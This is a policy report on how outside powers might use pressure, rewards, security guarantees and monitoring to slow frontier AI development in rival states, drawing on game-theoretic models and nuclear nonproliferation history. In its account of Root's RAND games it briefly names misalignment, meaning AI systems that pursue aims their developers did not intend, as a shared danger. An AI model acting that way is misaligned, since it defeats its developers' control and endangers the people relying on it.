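# Pressure, Rewards, Security Guarantees and Monitoring as Means to Slow Frontier AI Development in Contested States

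## The question, the states concerned and the tools available

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and in 2026 the heads of several American ones began to say that it should go more slowly. A government that takes this advice faces a problem familiar from arms control. It can slow its own laboratories, but it cannot assume that a rival will slow too, and if the rival carries on, the cautious state has given up an advantage without removing the danger. Outside powers can try to influence such a rival by penalizing continued development, rewarding restraint, promising protection, or monitoring closely enough to notice cheating. It is unclear how well these tools work between states that neither trust each other nor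 share an alliance. The question is harder for AI than for missiles or uranium because part of what a state would have to limit is software, which can be copied at almost no cost.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. President Trump rejected a slowdown because the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI,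 wins". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the same article, asked what cooperation on safety could look like to Beijing while Washington withholds the hardware.

Each side can point to the other as its reason for continuing. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," Trump told CBS in November, as quoted in the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*. He accepted safeguards in principle, but none that would put his country in second place. *Китай отговори*, a report on the September exchange by the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, describes the same fear as a dilemma for American companies, because China could in theory continue at full speed if they hold back. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers asking them to slow down together with American firms. None had answered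 when he spoke on 20 September, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026). One can infer little from their silence, since a company has little reason to accept a proposal its government has just publicly refused. The two governments have meanwhile agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but neither has publicly accepted a limit on development.

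### Where the frontier begins

A limit on AI development needs a threshold, and lawmakers have so far set it by the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Californian law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, estimates that the law's main duties apply to only five to eight firms, and the five it names are all American.

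A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better methods get more ability out of the same computation. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may match one trained above that threshold a year or two earlier. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), instead defines its subject by function, as systems that plan, reason and coordinate across broad intellectual work rather than narrow tools such as image recognition. This definition is closer to what governments worry about but harder to write into an agreement. An inspector can in principle estimate the size of a training run while it is under way, but a model's abilities become known only once the model exists.

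### Contested states

Scholars of international relations already use the term "contested states" in a narrow sense. Ker-Lindsay (2015), in *Engagement without recognition*, applies it to Northern Cyprus, Kosovo and Abkhazia, where other governments dispute either the territory's standing or whether it is a state at all. Discussing limits on AI requires a wider definition, in which a contested state is one that other governments cannot assume will show restraint, because it is a rival, because rival powers court it, or because its security or sovereignty is in dispute. Whether a state is contested therefore depends on which government is judging, and China and the United States are each contested from the other's point of view.

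The rivals include the two leaders in AI, the United States and China. Bego (2026) places them firmly ahead of everyone else in research, investment, computing power and talent in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. Trump puts China about a year behind the United States, though the Los Angeles Times notes that by some measures Chinese models are just as capable as American ones. Russia is a military rival of the United States and has domestic language models from the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex, but no frontier developer.

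Both sides court the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, among other states. None of the three trains models at the frontier. The two Gulf monarchies have capital, energy and national AI companies, but depend on American chips. The Emirates have also released their own family of models, Falcon. India has many engineers and a policy of relying less on imports. Bego traces that policy partly to fighting with Pakistan in which Indian high technology seemed to underperform. Bego also reports that in 2025 the government launched a dedicated technology fund and expanded its support for domestic defence technology companies.

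Another group is states whose security or sovereignty is in dispute, such as Taiwan, Iran, North Korea and Israel. Taiwan is also a contested state in the narrow sense. *New book explores how states lose international recognition*, from the DCU Conflict Institute, lists it with Kosovo and Abkhazia among the aspiring states from which other governments have withdrawn recognition. Taiwan trains no frontier models, but its factories make most of the advanced chips used to train them. Israel has strong research and a technology sector that Bego describes as closely intertwined with its army, but no developer on the scale of the leading American ones. Iran, which has been at war with the United States since early 2026, and North Korea have no known frontier projects, and sanctions stop both from buying AI chips openly.

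Whether so few countries will continue to matter depends on how much computing the next important AI abilities will require, which nobody yet knows. Pruet and colleagues observe that only a few countries produce frontier models now, although many groups are not far behind. If the next abilities require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, they expect only the United States and perhaps China to reach them, and an agreement between those two governments would address most of the problem. If the requirement turns out to be low, even small groups could develop destabilising military capabilities, and restraining only the leading countries would leave most of the danger in place.

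### What a frontier model needs

Developers build a frontier model from chips, electric power, algorithms, data and skilled labour, and the product is a file of numbers called the model weights. The chips, together with the data centres and power that run them, are called compute. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, and Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips, so it has an interest in this claim. Pruet and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Anthropic with similar interests, are more cautious. They write that the first developers to reach important thresholds have been those with enormous computing resources,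 but that algorithms have also improved very fast.

Control tends to start with the hardware because frontier training needs so much of it. An H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run typically gets some 40 percent of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s need a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations, and the site draws around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, but a frontier project still has to buy, house, power and cool a great deal of equipment. The supply chain is also narrow, because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print their circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Bego reports that some analysts doubt whether anyone else can develop an alternative.

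Electricity is also physical, but an outside power has much less control over it because a large state generates its own. Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026) reports Trump's complaint that China does not face the obstacles American companies face in powering data centres. Skilled people are scarce, but they move and take their knowledge with them. Bego notes that in 2026, for the first time, more technology workers left the United States for Europe than went the other way.

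The rest is easy to copy. Researchers publish algorithms or take them to their next employer, and much training data comes from the public internet. The weights are the easiest to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and crosses a fast network link in about a quarter of an hour. Anyone with the file and about a rack of suitable chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A competitor without the weights can still get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to reproduce some of its ability. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry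 called the accusation groundless and said distillation was a common practice in the industry.

A government can count and withhold the equipment needed to build a new model far more easily than it can recall a model that has already been released. Controls on equipment also become less effective over time, because each published improvement in algorithms lets the same chips do more.

### Stopping, slowing and preventing secret work

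Advocates of restraint in AI want different things. Some want development to stop. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that the campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Amodei wants development to slow but insists that he does not mean to halt it, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. A third aim is to prevent secret development, whatever the states concerned have agreed to do openly.

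The choice of means depends on whether the aim is to slow a state's AI development or stop it. An outside power can slow a state without its consent by denying it chips, and need not know exactly what the state is building, but it can hardly stop a capable state that way. A full stop requires a government to give up the whole benefit of further development, so it takes a very large threat or offer. The temptation to cheat is also greatest under a full stop, because everyone else has stopped. But a stop is simpler to check. If no one may train a large model, any large training run is a violation, whereas under an agreed slowdown inspectors must tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. Continuations, a personal blog, argues that a coarse agreement between the United States and China would be enough for a significant delay, because the next step, AI systems that improve their own successors,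 depends on massive additions of computing capacity. That holds only as long as no one finds a way to take the step with existing capacity.

Breakout is a move past an agreed limit, made secretly or in the open. The response window is the time a rival has to act before the result becomes irreversible. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond. If AI abilities improve gradually as resources grow, the window is long, and the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If abilities jump, a small lead may be decisive, giving the state that is behind a motive to cripple its rival's project early. Pruet and colleagues add that some advances might take place inside a small data centre that outsiders could barely observe. In that case, the window could close before rivals detected the breakout.

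### Four kinds of tool

Pressure is harm that one state inflicts or threatens in order to make another stop or slow frontier AI development. The main example in force is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. A more drastic form is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that rival powers deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

An inducement is a benefit or assurance offered in return for restraint. Washington could, for instance, offer a Gulf state a dependable supply of advanced chips on condition that it trains no model above an agreed size. VOA notes that the United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but such a licence is an inducement to slow down only if the buyer must accept limits on its AI development to get it.

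A security guarantee is a promise either to defend another state (a positive guarantee) or not to attack or coerce it (a negative guarantee). The United States, for example, has promised by treaty to defend Japan. It might also promise not to attack or sabotage Chinese data centres as long as China keeps to a limit on AI development.

Monitoring provides the evidence for verification, which means checking, by inspection, technical means or intelligence, that a state keeps to a limit. One method under discussion is location verification, which would let an exporter confirm where a chip is after the sale. Monitoring lets governments make the other tools conditional on compliance, though it gives no government a reason to hold back by itself. A threat to punish breakout deters little if nobody would notice the breakout, and a reward for restraint achieves nothing if the state takes it and continues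 in secret.

### Why states want frontier AI

A tool is unlikely to change a government's decision to develop frontier AI unless it addresses the government's reason for wanting the technology. Security is the reason governments give most readily. Pruet and colleagues conclude that if AI speeds up science and only the richest states can afford it, the others could face "military irrelevancy" unless an international agreement prevents this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has already sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

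Income is another motive. Trump has said that losing the competition would mean giving up a large source of revenue, according to Arab48, and Vesti.bg describes Beijing's support for Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as a policy for industrial productivity. Prestige is harder to isolate because officials seldom admit to it and it is usually mixed with the other motives. Bego expects governments to face pressure to rescue AI companies that they regard as pivotal for national prestige and security. Xi Jinping has presented China to the countries of the Global South as a pioneer of open-source AI.

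Outsiders may worsen fear of dependence more easily than any other motive. Bego recounts that in February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network during negotiations over minerals. By March 2026, 86 percent of Europeans in a poll she cites thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology. Most of them were citizens of allied countries. A government without an alliance has more reason to worry, and it may see an offer of American chips as one more thing that Washington could later take away.

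The effect of each tool also depends on a state's motives. Chip restrictions make it harder to seek security or income through AI, but they also confirm the fear of dependence. Bego finds both effects in China, where leaders recognise that the restrictions have hampered development and the state is paying for a domestic replacement for ASML's machines. A guarantee against attack may reassure a government that fears for its survival, but it does little for one that wants revenue. In Beijing's view, the United States is the hardest state to influence. It needs no one's protection and makes money from its lead, and its president says it will not slow down because China will not. China can answer that argument only by showing restraint that Washington can check.

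## What formal models say about threats, rewards and inspections

### A minimal model

A government that has agreed to a limit on AI development can keep to it or break out in secret. Let complying be worth R to that government, and let a breakout that nobody notices in time be worth B, a larger amount. If outsiders do notice in time, they respond and the government loses C. With p as the chance of timely detection, a breakout is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. Complying is at least as good when

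p ≥ (B − R) / (B + C).

To illustrate with invented numbers, if B = 10, R = 2 and C = 6, the fraction is 8/16, so outsiders need an even chance of catching a breakout in time. If they raise the value of complying to R = 4, for instance by supplying chips, the required chance falls to 6/16, or 0.375. If R stays at 2 but the state keeps a copy of the software it developed in breach of the agreement, C may fall to 1, because outsiders cannot recover hidden copies. The required chance is then 8/11, or about 0.73. If the copy is useful enough to leave a caught state as well off as if it had complied, the required chance is 1, and no real inspection system can deter the breakout.

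Threats of punishment raise C, inducements raise R and monitoring raises p. A security guarantee can affect two of these terms, because a promise not to attack makes complying safer, and losing that promise after a breach adds to the penalty.

Rewards look stronger than penalties of the same size. Raising R by 2 lowered the required chance to 0.375, while raising C by 2 lowers it only to 8/18, or 0.44. The difference arises because a complying state is certain to receive the reward, but a cheating state suffers the penalty only if someone catches it. This advantage disappears if a state that cheats in secret keeps collecting the reward. B then rises by 2 along with R, and the required chance is 0.44, the same as with the penalty. Outsiders also have to keep providing a reward for as long as the state complies, whereas they never have to carry out a threat that works.

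### How a pause runs out of time

The minimal model takes p as given. In practice, the chance of catching a breakout in time depends on how closely outsiders look and how long they have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a preprint by an economist at Texas A&M University, derives the time available from a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. The main numbers in its scenario come from *How to Pace the US Frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation. The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an agreed pause between the United States and China, and Gan offers his result as a test that any such agreement must pass. In his model, both countries stop research on more capable AI during the pause but continue safety research.

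The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than the follower's initial speed would suggest. In a simplified version with constant research speed a, diffusion rate δ and initial gap G, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, compared with G/(a + δG) months if it kept its initial speed.

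In the simplified version, a follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a halted leader first closes about 17 percent of the original gap per month, with 13 points of that coming from diffusion. The rate falls to about 10 percent when half the gap is left and to 3.4 percent at the very end, when all progress comes from the follower's own research. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculates that share from the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lag and the catch-up time, not from measurements of how fast anyone copies.

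The follower's twelve-month catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of the compute used for it. The capacity for research therefore doubles every year, although nobody is using it to build stronger models. A secret project that begins two years into the pause has four times the research capacity of one that begins on the first day, but the same distance to cover. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change, since both are frozen.

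This result depends on a pause that stops research but lets both countries keep building data centres. If the agreement also froze the follower's stock of chips, catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. Outside pressure can lengthen catch-up time, but only modestly. Hardware restrictions, modelled as a one-quarter cut in the speed of the follower's own research, raise it from 12 months to 13.5. Better protection of algorithms, modelled as a halving of diffusion, raises it to 14.9. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either measure.

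#### From time to an agreement

To find out how much time is enough, Gan adds a game in which each government decides whether to join the agreement and then whether to cheat. If inspectors find a secret advance in time, the other country restarts development and an open race follows. For each country, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, advancing while the rival waits 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Gan calculates these values from invented inputs. For example, control over the outcome is worth four times as much as survival without it, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

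The minimal inequality applies here, with C equal to −1.0 because a country that gets caught still receives 1.0 from the open race. The required chance of timely detection is therefore (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. The threat to restart is also believable, because racing yields 1.0 and waiting yields only 0.6.

Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times per month it would detect a secret project. With twelve months to respond, a rate of 0.032 per month gives the required 32 percent chance of detection. Halving the time doubles the required rate. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times the rate (27 is another invented number), and neither country will accept a loss greater than 1.5, the amount by which cooperation beats racing. The highest rate both will accept is therefore 0.056 per month, which deters a breakout only if the response window is at least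 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would reduce the value of cooperation to 0.70 for each country, and both would rather race.

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
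| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in an open race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and no diffusion | never |

Cheaper monitoring extends the time because the countries can buy more of it. The limit is month 31.8 because the agreed pause lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up, and the game no longer applies. Verified safety research extends the time by making cooperation more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more to prevent it. In Gan's simulation, matched safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe in a three-year pause by about a third. Gan applies this cut to the invented 10 percent, which lowers the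 critical window to 5.44 months.

The month 18.9 figure also depends on an assumption that the follower always has twelve months to answer a breakout by the leader, whereas Gan derives how quickly the follower could break out. If the leader's growing compute shortens the follower's time to respond as well, and twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The same date applies to two countries with equal abilities and equal compute. If a lead of only six months would be decisive between equals, then at the baseline cost of monitoring no agreement can start. The case of equals is relevant to the United States and China, whose best models are by some measures already about equally capable.

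The game also assumes that the leader suffers a strategic loss if the follower cheats and overtakes the leader's frozen models. Yet in Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months, because its own research is so much faster. Cheating therefore benefits this follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for a cyberattack.

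At the required rate of monitoring, 68 percent of breakouts would succeed if anyone attempted them. The agreement holds because a government that weighs its chances as Gan's model assumes will not try. A leader that wanted to cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent from the first day would need six times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost in the model, each country would spend about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and its monitoring cost covers only resources, although the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can endanger a state.

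### Games in which both sides sabotage

Gan assumes that both countries would be better off under mutual restraint than in a race and asks whether they can maintain it. Root's (2026) paper for the American research institute RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to the choices. It models the United States and China as playing a series of games on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can take over most or all human cognitive work.

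In the first game, the two countries meet only once. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which sabotage is the better choice for each country, whatever the other does. If Beijing cooperates, Washington gains by sabotaging it and pulling ahead. If Beijing sabotages, Washington does better to hit back than to suffer the damage alone. Beijing faces the same choice, so both sabotage and grow more slowly than if they had cooperated.

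Root then adds three complications, each of which makes competition and instability worse. AGI may bring "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, which raises both the value of being first and the danger of being second. The countries may face each other repeatedly, and they may be able to strike pre-emptively, which gives a state that expects a strike a reason to strike first. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last extension, which adds dangers that accumulate as development continues, such as misuse of AI, misalignment (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and the spread of the technology to others. Winning does not protect a country from these dangers, so both have a reason to cooperate on preventing proliferation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on the same race, Mazarr looks for stability in mutual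 restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, uses a simpler game without sabotage to give an exact condition for how large the shared danger must be before restraint can be the better choice. Each country develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of arriving first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the rival does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting c.

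To illustrate the change with invented numbers, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 2.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the one that accelerates, 3 for the other | 5 for the one that accelerates, 1 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

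With a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 when they would have got 6 if both had held back. With a cost of 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because 6 is better than 5. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because 3 is better than 1. This is what game theorists call a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable and which one occurs depends on what each side expects.

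With the low cost, each side would cheat if it could do so safely, so inspections have to support a punishment. With the high cost, neither side wants to cheat on a rival that complies, so inspections only need to reassure each side that the other is complying, which is much easier. But the high-cost case requires both governments to believe that the danger is large compared with the prize. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a very large difference between A and B, and a president who holds it will see a prisoner's dilemma even if experts do not. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries judge the risks and benefits alike, and list differing perceptions as a topic for future work.

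They also let the two countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. Repetition can support restraint because each side can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat is a weak deterrent if AGI may arrive in the next round and end the game. If AGI is far off, the returns in the rounds before it matter more, and restraint can hold as long as those returns are higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. Ongoing benefits during restraint, such as access to chips or markets, would therefore work best while both governments think AGI is distant. Root finds that repetition makes competition worse. The two results are compatible because, in both kinds of game, the effect of repetition depends on what the players gain in each round and how soon the contest ends.

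In Gan's model, however, shared danger can also weaken deterrence. His baseline example uses milder risks than the scenario it comes from, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of leading to catastrophe and a fully observed three-year pause reduces this to 2.3 percent. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. A danger great enough to make both sides want an agreement can therefore make the threat of resuming the race ineffective, and they would need another punishment, such as sanctions.

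### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper marked as preliminary, examines whether a leader in AI could offer knowledge as a reward in a bargain with a country that is behind. The bargain would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for a promise of civilian nuclear technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and also helps countries run them.

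In the model, two countries decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research sometimes yields a discovery, which brings some immediate benefit, and sometimes causes an accident that harms both countries. Any discovery may produce transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The country that gets there first gains from then on, and the other loses.

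Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, the bargain ends and both go back to acting on their own. The laggard saves the cost of research and receives discoveries that the leader has already tested. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting.

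Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, such a bargain works best if the laggard is hopelessly behind. When those advances bring more, the laggard would do research however far behind it was, and the leader has to be worried enough to share. A race is then avoidable only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, which the paper calls the Goldilocks effect. In one numerical example, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If losing the race is less harmful in this example, the bargain fails at every distance because the leader has too little to fear. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

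Paying the laggard in money instead of knowledge can fail for a reason that applies to many inducements. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind as the leader advances. Once it is too far behind to race effectively, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before it happens, and a leader that foresees that will not begin to pay. A single large payment at the start does not help, since the laggard can take it and continue its research. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. For some values in the model, however, payments work and sharing does not.

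The bargain can survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while continuing to receive the leader's discoveries. It still complies if the breakthrough is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are frequent or severe. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, and the leader must hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. This bargain can also hold, but it may collapse even when the leader has not cheated, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is withholding a discovery or has had a run of bad luck and has none to share.

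The bargain is less useful to a state that wants the frontier itself to slow down, because the leader continues its research. Sharing removes the pressure of a close competitor, which might allow the leader to take more care, but Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety. The laggard also has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first. A middle power courted by Washington and Beijing may give up little by accepting this, but China would have to give up a race it is trying to win, as would the United States if it fell behind.

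Copying weakens the bargain further. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard learns the leader's discoveries only if the leader shares them. In Gan's, most of the follower's initial progress comes from discoveries that reach it without any agreement. A leader whose methods leak this quickly has little knowledge left to offer. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could instead let the laggard use a model over the internet without learning how it works. The leader could withdraw that access after a breach, although the laggard might already have used the outputs for distillation. The laggard would keep whatever it had learned from shared discoveries or distillation. Civilian nuclear assistance carries a similar risk, since some of the research Stafford and Trager cite found that states that received it were more likely to pursue weapons.

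### What the models can and cannot settle

Several effects run in the same direction across the models. Restraint is easier to maintain when detection is faster and cheaper, when a breakout brings a smaller advantage, and when a state that gets caught loses more of what it gained. Secretly kept software lowers the penalty for a breach, so outsiders need a higher chance of detecting it.

For other quantities, even the direction of the effect depends on the circumstances. A longer lead gives the leader in Gan's scenario more time to respond, but in Stafford and Trager's model a long lead can remove the leader's reason to share anything. Greater danger turns the race in Abraham and colleagues' model into a coordination game, while in Gan's scenario it can make the threat to resume racing not credible. A policy that widens one country's lead, such as chip controls, may therefore help an agreement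 that rests on threats and harm one that rests on exchange.

None of the models can supply the values of its own inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he calls his dates boundaries for the chosen inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are very sensitive to those inputs. If a race between the two countries carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe instead of the scenario's 80 percent, cooperation is worth so little that his agreement can hold only for the first few days, at the baseline price of monitoring. Researchers can measure some of the missing quantities, including how quickly a follower catches up and how likely inspectors are to find a hidden project. They have no comparable way to measure how much a government values controlling the most powerful AI, and a government has good reason to misstate this in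 a negotiation.

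## What nuclear history shows about pressure and guarantees

Nuclear weapons provide the most evidence on how governments weigh a strategic technology against foreign threats and offers. Nine states have these weapons today, and many others could have built them but did not. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. During those decades, outside powers used sanctions, aid, promises of protection and inspections, often several at once, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

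### Why threatened sanctions work better than imposed ones

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that American sanctions against nuclear programmes have had most of their effect in cases where Washington did not impose them, so they look like a failure if only the imposed cases are counted. He combined a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 with his own data set of American sanctions episodes and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The most important factor in his account is how much a state depends on the United States for its economy and security.

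Miller compares the years before and after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. The Symington Amendment of 1976, for example, barred most American aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment technology without accepting full international inspections. After the change, states that depended on the United States were less likely to start a weapons programme, but sanctions against programmes already under way mostly failed.

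Both results follow if governments think ahead. A government that relies on American aid will not start a nuclear programme if it expects to lose that aid as a result, so Washington never has to punish it. The governments that do start are mainly those with little to lose, and sanctions seldom stop them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 governments want the bomb and 15 hold back for fear of sanctions. The other five go ahead, Washington sanctions them all, and one gives up. The imposed sanctions succeed in only one case in five, although the policy has prevented or ended 16 of the 20 possible programmes.

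Miller extended the study in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss in *Roundtable XI-9*. The book counts 22 cases of sanctions against a running programme, of which 3 succeeded. Miller expects such sanctions to work when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before the American laws existed and did not foresee the threat. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way after many countries joined in sanctions that the United States might otherwise have imposed alone.

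The reviewers accept that the threat of sanctions had some effect but question how much of the decline it explains. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, only six years before the date Miller uses to divide his sample. Miller accounts for whether each state had ratified the treaty, but the treaty may also have changed what every state expected. A statistical test could hardly separate the treaty's effect from that of the sanctions threat, because the periods after the two dates overlap so much. Julia Macdonald adds that the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s.

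Jayita Sarkar doubts that Washington applied its policy consistently enough to deserve so much credit. President Carter used waivers to keep fuel shipments going to India. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help and gave it military aid despite its nuclear programme. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Pakistan to show that a credible threat can halt a dependent state's existing nuclear programme. Pakistan nevertheless tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It depended on the United States, but that gave Washington little control while Washington also depended on Pakistan.

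All statistical work on this subject rests on few cases. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, reviewed the variables that earlier studies had proposed and found that few explain proliferation well and even fewer help to predict it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives some of the reasons. Governments hide their programmes, so researchers disagree about when each one began and ended, and changing a handful of dates can overturn a result. Miller's work is therefore better evidence that threats deter dependent states than of how many programmes those threats prevented.

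Miller also argues that rewards work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe disagrees. France and Pakistan, two of Miller's examples, expected American benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. In the minimal model, a reward likewise gives a state no reason to stop when the state keeps collecting it while cheating. Coe concludes that nobody has yet given conditional rewards a fair test in the nuclear field.

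### Why guarantees are hard to separate from threats

A state may also forgo a weapon because another state protects it. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, used a statistical comparison of many countries and a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and found that states with a security guarantee were significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, similarly argue from theory that a state wants the bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers.

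Protectors choose which states to guarantee, and this can distort comparisons between states with and without guarantees. If they protect the most endangered states, which are also the most tempted to build a bomb, guarantees will look less effective than they are, and if they protect only states that have already promised restraint, guarantees will look more effective. Causation can also run the other way. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that nuclear proliferation can strengthen great powers' commitments, so a state may gain better protection by frightening its protector.

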